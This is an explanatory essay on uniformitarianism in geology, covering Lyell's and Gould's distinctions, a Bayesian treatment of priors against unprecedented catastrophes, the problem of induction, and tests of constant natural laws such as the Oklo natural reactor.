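# Methodological and substantive uniformitarianism in geology, and the prior against unprecedented catastrophes

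## What Lyell claimed and how Gould divided it

Uniformitarianism is a family of claims in geology that the Earth's past resembled its present. One claim is about the laws of nature, another about the kinds of process that shape the ground, a third about the speed of those processes, and a fourth about the overall condition of the planet. Geologists have used the same word for all of them, most often in connection with the Scottish geologist Charles Lyell (1797–1875), and the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould did more than most to distinguish them. Geologists use each claim to infer what people have not observed from what they have, and people who doubt that some unprecedented disaster will happen usually reason in much the same way.

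### Hutton, Lyell and Whewell

The idea is older than Lyell. James Hutton (1726–1797) of Edinburgh presented a theory of the Earth in 1785 and published it in 1788. He proposed that erosion wears the continents down to sea level, the debris settles on the sea floor, and heat from below somehow raises it as new land, which then erodes too. On the Isle of Arran in 1787 he found beds of sandstone lying across the worn edges of steeply tilted older rock. The older rock must have formed, tilted and eroded before the sandstone settled on top, so the cycle had already happened at least once. Hutton saw "no vestige of a beginning, no prospect of an end". He published a longer version in 1795, and O'Hara, in *A Brief History of Geology*, attributes its small readership to his obtuse prose. His friend John Playfair restated the theory readably in 1802, and Lyell took the epigraph of his own first volume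 from Playfair.

In *Principles of Geology*, published in three volumes between 1830 and 1833, Lyell set out to explain past changes to the earth's surface by what his subtitle calls "causes now in operation". The first two volumes survey those causes: rivers, tides, volcanoes and earthquakes, then living things. The third uses them to explain the rocks. Chancellor, in *Lyell, Darwin and the principle of reasoning in geology*, traces this strategy to Newton's test that a cause must first be known to exist from observation and must then be adequate to produce the effect. To meet the second condition, Lyell relied mainly on time, asking readers to multiply the small changes in the historical record over millions of years.

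Lyell's favourite example was the so-called Temple of Serapis, actually a Roman market, at Pozzuoli near Naples. Its standing columns are about 12 metres tall. The lowest 4 metres are smooth, and marine molluscs have bored into the next 3 metres or so. Lyell concluded that the ground had sunk, that volcanic debris had covered the foot of the columns while the sea stood higher up, and that the site had then risen again, all within about sixteen centuries and without toppling the columns. This is good evidence that ordinary ground movements can shift land by several metres in historical time, but it doesn't show whether land elsewhere ever moved faster.

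William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, coined the name in an anonymous 1832 review of Lyell's second volume. He asked whether the changes between one geological state and the next had been "on a long average, uniform in their intensity", or whether they had come in "epochs of paroxysmal and catastrophic action" with quieter times between. He called those who held the first view Uniformitarians and those who held the second Catastrophists. Romano (2015), in *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*, takes the name to refer to rates and intensities, while Chancellor ties it to Hutton's picture of an Earth without direction. Whewell's question is about intensity, which supports Romano's reading.

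The word "uniformitarianism" did not originally refer to the constancy of natural law on either reading. Dresow (2026) points out in *Lyell, interrupted* that virtually all of Lyell's contemporaries, including the catastrophists, believed natural law was constant, so a name for that belief would not have distinguished one party from another.

Whewell's phrase "on a long average" matters because Lyell knew that earthquakes and eruptions could be violent, and he used the records of Vesuvius in AD 79 and Calabria in 1783 to build his case. But he denied that such violence had ever been concentrated in short, worldwide convulsions that caused most of the changes to the Earth's surface.

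### The letter to Murchison

Lyell's shortest statement of his programme is in a letter he wrote to Roderick Murchison, a fellow geologist, on 15 January 1829, a year before the first volume of his book appeared. He wrote that the book would try to establish "the principle of reasoning in the science", with all his geology brought in as illustration. His principles were that, as far back as anyone can look, no causes whatever had acted "but those now acting", and that "they never acted with different degrees of energy ...".

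Lyell joins two claims with "and", which obscures how different they are. The first is that every kind of cause that shaped the old rocks still shapes the ground today. The second is that these causes have always acted with the same strength as they do now.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. Suppose that a lake burst its dam long ago and sent a hundred times more water down a valley than any flood on record. The flood would be consistent with the first claim, because running water is a cause now acting, but it would contradict the second, because its energy was far outside present experience. The early atmosphere held almost no free oxygen, and rock weathered under it by chemical routes that no longer operate in the open air. Such a process would contradict the first claim even if it was slow and gentle.

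Neither claim follows from the other, yet Lyell offered both as principles of reasoning and expected a whole system to arise "necessarily" from admitting them. The methodological claim can pass for a rule about how to reason, but the substantive claim describes how violent the past was, and the natural way to test it is to look at the evidence. Chancellor notes that by 1830 geologists accepted the methodological claim as their starting point, and that the substantive claim set Lyell against almost all his colleagues.

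Murchison was one of them. In 1854, a quarter of a century after he received the letter, he declared that he followed Lyell in reasoning from the present to the past and believed in constant laws of nature. But in the same sentence he departed from Lyell by maintaining that the Earth's crust showed, at intervals, "causes in action of much greater intensity" than any that humans had witnessed.

### From four meanings to two, and back to four

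Others made the same distinction in passing, long before systematic schemes appeared. Romano cites the geologist Joseph Prestwich, who wrote in 1895 that volcanic action fitted a uniformity "of kind or law" but not of degree.

The Dutch historian of science Reijer Hooykaas distinguished four meanings of uniformity in 1963. Uniformity of law holds that the laws of nature are constant. Uniformity of methodology holds that the right hypotheses about the geological past are those with some analogy today. Uniformity of kind holds that past and present causes are the same in kind, have the same energy and produce the same effects. Uniformity of degree holds that geological circumstances have stayed the same. None of the four requires any other, and not all uniformitarians have held all four. The scheme fits Lyell's letter awkwardly, because the third meaning combines the letter's two halves, kind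 and energy, while "degree" refers to the condition of the Earth and not to Lyell's "degrees of energy".

Gould's first scientific paper, "Is uniformitarianism necessary?" (1965), distinguished two kinds of uniformitarianism. He defined substantive uniformitarianism as "a testable theory of geologic change" in which rates or material conditions are uniform through time, and methodological uniformitarianism as the procedural assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. He concluded that neither was necessary, for opposite reasons.

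Gould argued that substantive uniformitarianism is false because evidence from the rocks contradicts it. He argued that believing it also does harm, because a geologist who assumes in advance that everything happened slowly will not propose a fast event even when there is evidence for one in the rocks.

The methodological sense is true, or at least indispensable, but it is not specific to geology. To draw any general conclusion from a finite number of observations, a scientist has to assume that what holds here and now holds elsewhere and at other times. Chemists and physicists assume this without giving it a special name. Geologists once had a reason to state it, when a few scriptural writers still explained strata by supernatural causes. By 1965, Gould thought, geologists no longer had to "take special pains to affirm the scientific nature of our discipline". He concluded that they should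 drop the methodological sense as superfluous, along with the substantive sense, which he considered false.

How much this proves depends on how each half is defined. The false half, substantive uniformitarianism, can be read in three ways. Lyell wrote "never" in his letter, and a single flood of unprecedented size is enough to refute that. Whewell's version, which claims only that change is uniform on a long average, is harder to refute. Romano observes that one catastrophe does not refute it, and that a critic would have to show that violent episodes were crowded into short periods and remade the whole globe. The claim can also be read as an expectation about what usually happens, and exceptions do not make such an expectation worthless.

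Gould's 1965 definition of methodological uniformitarianism, the half he called superfluous, covers only the constancy of natural laws. The first claim in Lyell's letter to Murchison, about kinds of cause, has no clear place in Gould's division. It differs from the constancy of law because a geologist can hold every law fixed and still explain a rock by a process nobody has ever seen, provided the process obeys those laws. The argument that all science already assumes constant laws therefore does not make the advice to prefer known processes redundant.

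In *Time's Arrow, Time's Cycle* (1987), Gould adopted four meanings of uniformity that the historian Martin Rudwick had found in the *Principles* in 1972. He classed uniformity of law and process as method because, he wrote, nobody can observe at an outcrop that the laws of nature are constant, so geologists assume such things before they go there. This may not be quite right about law. He classed uniformity of rate and state as substantive claims, which an outcrop can contradict, and he accused Lyell of passing them off as method.

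| Claim | What it holds | A geological example | Gould's heading in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity of law | The laws of nature are the same at all times and places. | Grains of sand sank through water under the same gravity three billion years ago as they do today. | Method |
| Uniformity of process (actualism) | Explain the past by kinds of cause known to operate now, unless the evidence demands others. | Mollusc borings high on a Roman column mean that the ground sank and rose, as it still does around Naples. | Method |
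| Uniformity of rate (gradualism) | Causes have always acted at about their present speed and intensity. | A river cut its valley by the same slow wear that goes on in its bed now. | Substance |
| Uniformity of state | The Earth changes continually but in no overall direction. | The warm climate of the Coal Measures, with its tree ferns, was one swing about a mean, and such warmth will return. | Substance |

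The first line is what Gould called methodological uniformitarianism in 1965. Romano equates Gould's substantive uniformitarianism of that year with the third line alone, though Gould's phrase "material conditions" seems to cover the fourth as well. The two halves of Lyell's letter correspond to the second and third lines.

Other writers use the labels differently. The biologist Ernst Mayr, who counted six meanings of uniformitarianism, called the constancy of law "actualism". *Discorditarianism*, an article in the January 2026 issue of *GSA Today*, cites Gould's 1965 paper but classes uniform rates, processes and laws all as "substantive", whereas Gould had divided them between his two categories. Romano calls the result semantic chaos. Dresow had argued against that diagnosis in *Uniformitarianism Re-Examined, or the Present is the Key to the Past* (2023), attributing the quarrels to real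 disagreement about substantive questions. Murchison's dispute with Lyell supports Dresow's view, since the two men understood each other and disagreed about how violent the past had been.

### Priors, evidence and Bayes' rule

Enough evidence must override a preference for known processes or present rates, and probability theory offers a way to work out how much is enough.

A prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question. It is often easier to state it as odds, that is, the probability of the hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence: how much more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, multiplies the two:

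$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

Here *H* is the hypothesis, *R* is the rival hypothesis, *E* is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The term on the left is the odds after the evidence, the first term on the right is the prior odds, and the last term is the likelihood ratio.

A hypothetical valley contains a bed of very large boulders, left either by a single enormous flood or by the ordinary action of the river. For simplicity, this example ignores other explanations. A geologist knows that ordinary rivers shaped most valleys, so she starts by giving the flood odds of 1 to 50, or about a 2 per cent chance. She estimates that 60 per cent of valleys that had such a flood would contain boulders like these, compared with 3 per cent of valleys that did not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20. Multiplying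 her initial odds by this ratio gives 20 to 50, a probability of about 29 per cent. The flood is now a serious possibility, but the river is still the more likely explanation.

Now she finds a dry channel cut into rock high above the present stream, a feature ten times more likely under the flood hypothesis than under the river hypothesis. If the boulders make the channel neither more nor less likely under either hypothesis, she can multiply her odds by ten. This gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the flood, so she should consider it 80 per cent probable.

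A colleague who weighs the clues in exactly the same way but starts at odds of 1 to 5,000 ends at 1 to 25, or just under 4 per cent. They disagree about the flood only because their priors differ. More clues of the same strength would eventually convince the colleague, but no number of them would convince a geologist who took the second half of Lyell's letter literally, because he gives the flood prior odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

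## Uniformity of law

In the boulder example, the geologist had to estimate how often such boulders would lie in valleys with and without an enormous flood. These estimates come from watching water move stone today, or from physics tested today. They apply to an ancient valley only if gravity was as strong then, water was as dense, and friction held boulders to the river bed in the same way. If any of that might have been different, she could not tell how probable the boulders were under either hypothesis, so she would have no likelihood ratio.

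Uniformity of law lets a geologist work out what traces any proposed event would have left, whether the event was gentle or violent. It gives her no reason to think, before she examines the evidence, that a violent event is less likely than a gentle one.

### Hume's objection

As Dresow notes, Lyell wrote in the first volume of the *Principles* that the value of all geological evidence depended on confidence in "the permanency of the laws of nature", because we can reason by analogy from the present to the past only if those laws are constant.

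The English philosopher John Stuart Mill extended the point to all reasoning from experience in *A System of Logic* (1843). A geologist might see currents raise ripples in sand, find the same ripples in old sandstone, and conclude that a current once flowed there. Mill held that every such argument has an unstated major premise, that the course of nature is uniform. Gould made much the same argument in 1965, that every science has to assume constant laws.

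These arguments show that geologists need the assumption, not that it is true. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had raised the difficulty a century before Mill. Logic alone can't establish that the laws are constant, since supposing that gravity was once twice as strong involves no contradiction. Experience can't establish it either. The law of gravity has held every time anyone has checked, but to conclude that it also held when nobody was checking, we have to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is what we were trying to prove. Norton (2009), in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, takes Hume's problem to show that no rule of inductive inference can be justified.

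Mill was particularly vulnerable to this objection because he thought that people learn the uniformity of nature itself by induction. Few of his readers would have attributed the objection to Hume, though. According to McCaskey (2020), people in the 1870s knew Hume as a historian of England and a critic of miracles, and his books on the theory of knowledge were out of print.

Philosophers usually state the problem of induction about the future, asking how anyone knows that the sun will rise tomorrow. A geologist reasons from the present to the past. She can't test her inference by waiting, but she can look for traces that a different law would have left.

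### Simplicity and local facts

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman offered one reply in "Uniformity and Simplicity", a 1967 paper for the Geological Society of America. According to Dresow, Goodman argued that uniformitarianism, in the sense of constant laws, is only a policy of preferring the simplest explanation, all else being equal.

Goodman's best-known puzzle helps explain why he would want to replace "uniformity" with something else. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Expecting nature to stay uniform therefore supports two incompatible predictions about the emeralds nobody examines before that date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that induction requires distinguishing properties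 that people may project onto new cases from those they may not.

Suppose that gravity has weakened steadily as the universe has aged. A physicist could describe this as a change in the law, or could write a single unchanging formula that includes the age of the universe. Since almost any history is "uniform" under some formula, calling the laws of nature uniform excludes very little. If there is no evidence that gravity has weakened, the objection to the hypothesis is that it adds a complication the observations don't require.

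This makes the assumption more modest and easier to give up when there is evidence against it. But it doesn't answer Hume, who could ask why a simpler hypothesis should be more likely to be true.

The philosopher John Norton rejects the demand for a universal principle. Norton (2014) argues in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* that facts about a particular subject license inductions about it. A chemist who melts a few samples of bismuth can infer the melting point of all bismuth, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. She can't do the same with wax, because different waxes are different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, and only the facts about bismuth and wax make one good and the other bad. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, his original statement of the theory, Norton also says that a reasoner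 can assess an induction's risk by investigating the facts behind it.

A blog review of Norton's work, *John Norton* (2011), raises the obvious difficulty for a geologist. A sceptic can grant that elements have uniform properties and then ask how the chemist knows that they will still have them tomorrow. If she replies with a general claim that such facts persist, she has brought back the principle that Norton wanted to do without. Norton's answer is that the sceptic wrongly expects knowledge to form a hierarchy, with each fact resting on a more basic one below it. Another critic, Richard Dawid, has argued that some reasonable inductions have no local fact behind them at all, a challenge that Peden (2023) examines in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*

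The blog's objection is strong when applied to the laws of nature, because their persistence through time is what is in doubt. But Norton's approach suggests that geologists can usefully take one law or constant at a time and ask what evidence there is that it has stayed the same, rather than defend the constancy of nature as a whole.

### The reactor at Oklo

Gould classed uniformity of law as method because nobody can observe at an outcrop that the laws are constant. In *Historical Science*, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson (1963) had similarly called constancy an "unprovable postulate", to be accepted because a rational interpretation of history needs it and nothing known about history contradicts it. But the lack of contradiction counts as evidence only if a change in the laws would have left detectable traces. One place to look for such traces is a uranium mine at Oklo in Gabon.

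In June 1972 French analysts noticed that ore from Oklo contained slightly less uranium-235 than the 0.7202 per cent standard elsewhere. Fujii's *Oklo Constraint on the Time-Variability of the Fine-Structure Constant* explains that the deposit had sustained a nuclear chain reaction about 1.8 billion years ago, which used up some of the uranium-235. The geochemist Paul Kuroda had predicted natural reactors 17 years before the discovery. Geologists have since found 16 reactor zones in the area.

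The reactor produced large numbers of neutrons, and samarium-149 absorbs slow neutrons very readily, turning into samarium-150. Ordinary samarium contains about 0.9 atoms of samarium-149 for every atom of samarium-147, while samarium in the Oklo ore contains about 0.02. The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter realised that he could use this shortage to test whether the fine-structure constant, α, had changed. This constant is about 1/137 and sets the strength of the electromagnetic force.

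His method relies on a resonance, a neutron energy at which a nucleus absorbs neutrons especially well. As *Constancy of the Constants of Nature* recounts, Shlyakhter noticed that the resonance in samarium-149 has an extremely low energy, 0.0973 electronvolts. This energy is what remains after much larger nuclear and electrical energies almost cancel. A slight change in α would change the electrical energy by only a tiny fraction, but that change could still be large compared with 0.0973 electronvolts.

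Physicists first use the samarium ratio to calculate how readily the nuclei absorbed neutrons while the reactor was running. From that they work out the energy of the resonance at the time and compare it with today's. Finally, they use a model of the nucleus to convert any shift in energy into a change in α. Davis and Hamdan (2015), in *Reappraisal of the limit on the variation in α implied by Oklo*, write the last step as

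$$\Delta E = k_\alpha \frac{\Delta\alpha}{\alpha} + k_q \frac{\Delta X}{X}$$

Here Δ*E* is the shift in the resonance energy, and Δα/α is the fractional change in α. *X* is the average mass of the two lightest quarks relative to the energy scale of the strong nuclear force, and each *k* measures how sensitive the resonance is to one of these quantities.

If *X* has not changed, the second term is zero. Davis and Hamdan allow a shift of at most 0.023 electronvolts since the reactor ran, and put the size of *k*<sub>α</sub> at about 2.5 million electronvolts before corrections. Dividing the shift by *k*<sub>α</sub> gives a change in α of at most about 9 parts in a billion. After corrections for the shape and excitation of the nucleus, their published limit is 11 parts in a billion (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) at 95 per cent confidence.

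*The Oklo bound on the time variation of the fine-structure constant revisited* (Damour and Dyson, 1996) gave a limit about ten times looser. It used a sensitivity less than half as large, partly because its formula for the size of the nucleus contained two transcription errors. Both limits are consistent with no change in α.

Atomic clocks test the same constant over a much shorter period. Lide, Hardin and Sanner (2026), in *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts*, measured the ratio of two light frequencies that a single ytterbium ion absorbs. A drift in α would make this ratio drift about seven times as fast. They combined their result with a decade of German measurements and obtained a yearly fractional change in α of (2.4 ± 2.7) × 10⁻¹⁹, which is consistent with zero. An earlier result from the German apparatus alone, (1.8 ± 2.5) × 10⁻¹⁹, has a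 slightly smaller uncertainty, but the newer one adds a check from a separate laboratory.

Averaged over 1.8 billion years, the Oklo limit comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ a year, several times looser than the limit from clocks. But nobody knows whether any change was steady. *The 229Th Isomer* (2026), a review of a possible nuclear clock, notes that converting geological limits into yearly rates depends on a model. If α changed long ago and then stopped changing, the Oklo samples might show a change that a modern clock would not detect.

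Some astronomers think they have seen the fine-structure constant, α, vary. Davis and Hamdan describe a study of light passing through 128 distant gas clouds, which suggested that α used to be smaller by about 6 parts in a million. Later work suggested that it varied across the sky instead. Other astronomers then found distortions in the instruments, and a dedicated programme began to check the results. Astronomers evidently treat the constancy of α as something observation could overturn, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists only presuppose it.

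### What the tests hold constant

Tests of one constant still depend on others. *Search for Variations of Fundamental Constants* (2022) notes that the Oklo calculation assumes a constant supply of neutrons while the reactor was active. The calculation also depends on the reactor's temperature, which Damour and Dyson considered very uncertain. Geologists date the reactor by radioactive decay, which assumes that decay rates have not changed.

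Quark masses are a more serious problem because, if they changed along with α, the two terms in the equation could cancel and leave the resonance where it was. For this reason, *Searching for variations in the fine-structure constant and the proton-to-electron mass ratio* (2012) dismisses the Oklo limit on α as dependent on a "wholly unjustified assumption" that *X* has stayed the same.

Davis and Hamdan reply that the limit requires only a weaker assumption. The resonance is at least four times as sensitive to *X* as to α. If the fractional change in *X* was more than half as large as that in α, its effect would be too large for the change in α to cancel, and their limit would stand. The limit fails only if *X* changed by a smaller, non-zero amount. In the theories they examined that link the two quantities, *X* changes by more than α does, often tens of times more. That makes a cancellation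 unlikely, but only if one of those theories is roughly right.

Teller tested the strength of gravity in a similar way, using the history of life. The physicist Paul Dirac had proposed that the gravitational constant *G* falls in inverse proportion to the age of the universe, so that gravity was stronger in the past. In 1948 Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist, worked out what this would have done to the Earth's climate. John Barrow retraces the steps in *Varying Alpha* (2009). The Sun's luminosity *L* varies as *G*⁷, and the radius *R* of the Earth's orbit varies as 1/*G*. With stronger gravity the Sun would have been brighter and the Earth closer to it, so the absolute temperature *T* at the surface would follow

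$$T \propto \left(\frac{L}{R^2}\right)^{1/4} \propto G^{9/4} \propto t^{-9/4}$$

where *t* is the age of the universe. Teller took the present age to be about 2 billion years, the accepted figure at the time. For 200 to 300 million years ago, he obtained a surface close to the boiling point of water. Fossils show that animals were living then, so he concluded that Dirac was probably wrong.

Astronomers soon revised the age of the universe upwards. With today's figure of 13.8 billion years, and a present average temperature of 15°C, the same formula makes the Earth only about 10 degrees warmer 200 million years ago. The Earth would have been at boiling point about 1.5 billion years ago. Algae are older than that, so Teller's argument can still be made using their fossils instead.

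According to *Gravitation and the earth sciences* (2015), the physicist Dirk ter Haar objected in 1950 that Teller had ignored clouds, which would have cooled a hotter Earth, and had assumed that the Sun's material always let radiation through equally well. Robert Dicke of Princeton later included water vapour and clouds in his own calculations. He concluded that "the atmosphere is complicated" and found no particular difficulty in accounting for ancient life under a weakening *G*.

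Sahni and Shtanov (2014), in *Can a variable gravitational constant resolve the Faint Young Sun Paradox?*, used past climate to argue in the opposite direction. Models of the Sun suggest that it was about 25 per cent fainter four billion years ago, so the oceans should have frozen, but evidence suggests they were liquid. Sahni and Shtanov calculate that the oceans would not have frozen if *G* had been a few per cent higher at the time. More greenhouse gas in the early atmosphere could have had the same effect, so liquid oceans are weak evidence about gravity either way.

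*Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) describes how Dicke and his student James Peebles looked to meteorites, which have no atmosphere, for a test of whether *G* changes. A brighter Sun would have warmed the meteorites and driven out argon, which accumulates as radioactive potassium decays, so they would now appear younger than they are. The method could only limit the change in *G* to about 1 part in 10 billion a year, which is too coarse to exclude Dirac's rate in a universe 13.8 billion years old.

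Gould's claim therefore needs qualifying. Nobody could test the constancy of every law at once, because interpreting the measurements requires assuming that some laws stayed fixed. But physicists can test one constant by assuming that others held steady, and then test some of those by different methods. Each result depends on its assumptions, so the case for constancy is stronger where several methods agree and would not all fail for the same reason, as with Oklo and the atomic clocks.

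### Constant laws and changing rates

Even if the laws of nature have never changed, the processes they govern may have run at different speeds in the past. Lyell sometimes wrote as though constant laws implied constant speeds. In another passage that Dresow quotes, he described how people once regarded eclipses, earthquakes and floods as prodigies, and gradually learned that many such events depend on "fixed and invariable laws". The educated observer, he continued, becomes convinced of "the undeviating uniformity of secondary causes", meaning natural causes as opposed to God's direct action. This history may be fair, but a flood can obey the laws of physics and still be far larger than any seen today.

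Adam Sedgwick, professor of geology at Cambridge, made this objection to the Geological Society of London in 1831. He argued that Lyell had confused the unchanging laws of matter with "the mutable results arising from their irregular combination". Lyell's theory, in his view, depended on the assumption that people had already seen every combination of materials and every force that nature had ever produced. Sedgwick said this limited nature "by the poverty of our own knowledge".

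Simpson drew the same distinction in more modern terms. He called the properties and laws of matter "immanent", and the arrangement of matter at a given moment its "configuration". Gravity is immanent, whereas a glacier's position is part of a configuration. What happens next depends on both, and because configurations keep changing, the same laws produce different processes at different speeds. Simpson thought volcanoes and glaciers had plainly acted on different scales in the past than they do today.

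Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who championed Darwin, used a more everyday illustration in an 1869 address to the same society. He said that a clock is a model of regular action, but its striking is "essentially a catastrophe". Its maker could have the hammer set off a barrel of gunpowder or release a deluge at irregular intervals, and the machinery would still be as regular as ever. Huxley imagined two schools of clock theorists, one studying the pendulum and the other the hammer.

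A geological fault can behave like Huxley's clock. Suppose that two blocks of crust are moving past each other at 3 centimetres a year, but friction locks them together along the fault between them. The rock on either side bends, and the stress on the fault rises steadily:

$$\tau(t) = \tau_0 + kvt$$

Here τ₀ is the stress just after the last earthquake, *v* is the speed of the blocks, *t* is the time since that earthquake, and *k* is the stress that each metre of movement adds. In this hypothetical case, *k* is 0.5 megapascals per metre, and the fault slips when the stress has risen by 3 megapascals. That takes 6 metres of movement, or 200 years. The fault then slips 6 metres in perhaps ten seconds, the stress falls back to τ₀, and the process starts again.

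While it is slipping, the fault moves about 600 million times faster than the blocks do on average. The equation has not changed, and stress is still supplied at a constant rate. Over 10,000 years the fault averages exactly 3 centimetres a year, so it satisfies Whewell's test of being uniform "on a long average". Yet someone who watched it for 150 years between earthquakes would see no slip.

Suppose another stretch of the fault is twice as strong and slips only after the stress has risen by 6 megapascals. It will stay locked for 400 years and then slip 12 metres. If written records in the area go back only 300 years, they may contain no slip of that size, and on their own would give a geologist no reason to expect one. But a geologist who measured the bending of the rock and knew the fault's strength could predict it from the same laws that govern the smaller earthquakes.

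## Uniformity of process

The laws of nature permit far more processes than have ever happened on Earth. If a geologist finds scratches on a slab of old rock, she can't determine from physics alone what made them. Under uniformity of process, or actualism, she first considers the kinds of cause that operate now.

### From a modern glacier to an old pavement

A glacier freezes stones into its base and drags them across the rock underneath as it slides downhill. Where a glacier has recently melted back, the bare rock is smooth and has long parallel scratches, or striations, running in the direction the ice moved. Many of the loose stones are also scratched and have flat faces where the ice ground them down. The melting ice drops these stones in a jumble with clay and sand, whereas a river would separate the fine material from the coarse.

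At Nooitgedacht, near Kimberley in South Africa, a surface of ancient lava has parallel scratches like these. The same region has a rock about 300 million years old made of hardened mud with stones of every size, some of them flat-faced and scratched. Because the traces match, a geologist infers that ice once slid across what is now a warm, dry plain.

She then has to check whether anything else could have made the scratches. Blocks of rock sliding past each other along a fault also polish and groove their surfaces. A thick slurry of mud and boulders can scratch a valley bed, and a drifting iceberg can plough the sea floor. But a fault would leave rock from the opposite block against the scratched face, and a slurry would mostly carry stones from the slopes above it. An ice sheet can leave scratches that point the same way over a wide area, beneath stones from distant outcrops.

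Ice and slurries of boulders both leave scratches, so scratches alone may barely distinguish them, with a likelihood ratio close to one. Stones from distant outcrops distinguish them much better.

The philosopher Carol Cleland uses the term "smoking gun" for a trace that one hypothesis explains and its rivals don't. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, illustrates the search for one with the Higganum dike, a ridge of basalt in his Connecticut town, which is 25 to 30 metres wide and runs for many miles. The dike formed about 200 million years ago, when magma forced its way into the surrounding rock. The magma might have risen straight up through cracks or flowed in sideways from a volcano. Observations in Iceland suggest that sideways flow can build a very similar ridge.

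The shape of the ridge could not settle the question, so Philpotts and Asher collected rock samples in the early 1990s and looked for signs of the direction of flow. They examined crystals that the moving magma had rotated and small ramps in the rock near the edges of the dike. They concluded that magma had risen from the mantle in a finger-like plume and then spread outwards, with some of it flowing back, and they proposed that a row of such plumes had built the whole dike. This modified version of the sideways hypothesis did not quite match either of the original options.

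Researchers can sometimes make the modern traces that they compare with ancient ones. Turner mentions a study in which scientists had birds run through mud to learn how the spacing of footprints depends on speed. The effects of long periods of time are harder to reproduce. Frodeman points out in *Geological reasoning* that a visitor to the Carolina coast can watch an animal dig a burrow, but nobody can watch what happens to that burrow over the next 100 million years. A geologist who compares a fresh trace with an ancient one therefore has to allow for everything that has altered the ancient one since it formed.

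### The true-cause standard

Lyell took from Newton the test that a cause must be known to exist and be adequate to produce the effect. He and his contemporaries called a cause that passed this test a *vera causa*, or true cause.

The astronomer John Herschel explained the standard in his *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy* (1831). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Darwinism*, he took his first two extended examples of finding causes from the first volume of Lyell's *Principles*.

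One example is Herschel's discussion of seashells in rocks high above the sea. He dismisses two earlier explanations, a "plastic virtue" in the soil and the influence of the stars, as "figments of fancy". Others thought that pilgrims had dropped the shells. Pilgrims did carry scallop shells, but they could account for only a few shells beside well-used mountain passes. Another explanation was fermentation, which is a real process, but nobody has ever seen it produce a shell in a rock. The remaining explanation is that shellfish died on the sea floor and sank into mud that later rose to become land. Shellfish die and are covered by mud every day, and people had seen the sea bed become dry land often enough for Herschel to accept that as a true cause too.

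A cause can exist and be powerful enough to produce an effect without having produced it. A glacier could have scratched the lava at Nooitgedacht, but that does not prove that one did. Hodge finds this further requirement in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which he reads as arguing separately that natural selection exists, that it is adequate to form new species, and that it was responsible for forming the existing ones. In the glacial example, modern glaciers show that the cause exists and is adequate, while the far-travelled stones help to show that it was responsible for the scratches.

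Herschel's other example reflects less well on the standard. Fossils indicated that much of the globe had once been warmer. Some geologists attributed this to the whole Earth cooling from a molten state, and others to volcanoes having once been far more active. Herschel ruled out both as true causes because nobody knew that either had happened. He preferred Lyell's theory that climate changes as land and sea change places, since erosion and uplift were known to exist. Ruse (1976), in *Charles Lyell and the Philosophers of Science*, notes that the theory also drew on present phenomena such as the Gulf Stream.

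Herschel rejected the Earth's cooling as an explanation of the ancient climates because nobody had yet shown that it was real. Geologists now accept that the Earth was once largely molten and has been cooling ever since. The cooling is still a poor explanation, but only because it supplies too little heat. Heat from the interior reaches the surface at less than a tenth of a watt per square metre, while the planet absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight.

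### Whewell's objection

William Whewell thought the standard would make mistakes like this one inevitable. If it allows only known causes, he wrote, it is "an injurious limitation of the field of induction". Dresow quotes him asking why we shouldn't try to learn an unknown cause from its effects. On the Isle of Wight, rock layers that formed flat now stand nearly upright. If they appear to have tilted in one convulsion, Whewell saw no reason to explain them by thousands of small movements just because small movements are what people have seen.

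Lyell's supporters pointed to astronomy, which had explained the heavens by gravity, a force everyone experiences. Whewell asked whether the founders of astronomy would have deserved credit for assuming in advance that the planets' motions came from a chosen class of known causes. When Newton first tried to explain the Moon's motion by gravity, his figures did not match its observed motion because he relied on faulty measurements. Whewell argued that Newton would have been wrong to insist that everyone overlook the mismatch because gravity was a known cause.

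The standard could also accept a mistaken cause, because people can see an effect without understanding what produces it. Many physicists thought that electricity was a fluid. Since electricity had visible mechanical effects, the fluid seemed to qualify as a true cause, and Whewell took this to show how "delusive" Newton's rule could be.

Whewell proposed a test he called consilience to replace the requirement of prior acquaintance with a cause. An unfamiliar cause inferred from one set of facts passes the test if it also explains a second, seemingly unrelated set. Whewell thought this gave the cause a reality that it lacked when it explained only the facts that had suggested it. In Bayesian terms, the new facts contribute their own likelihood ratio, and nobody chose the hypothesis to fit them.

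Some of this objection concerns uniformity of rate rather than uniformity of process. Whewell, in *History of the Inductive Sciences*, described catastrophes as changes of "a kind and intensity quite different from the common course of events". The convulsion on the Isle of Wight challenges Lyell mainly on the force of geological causes, because ordinary earthquakes also move the ground. The argument about learning a cause from its effects also applies to kinds of cause.

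Herschel's text contains much of an actualist's reply. A stone whirled in a sling stays in its circle because the string pulls on it, and whoever holds the string can feel the pull. The Moon also circles without flying off, so Herschel infers that something pulls it towards the Earth, although there is no string. He says people continually learn in this way of causes too well hidden to discover directly. He advises starting a search with known causes, but even allows that it may lead to a cause or law that is "altogether new".

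An actualist can add that unknown causes are too easy to invent. A geologist who may propose any process can always design one that produces exactly the scratches she sees. She can watch glaciers at work elsewhere to estimate how often they leave such scratches and what else they leave, but she has no independent way to estimate either for a process she can't observe.

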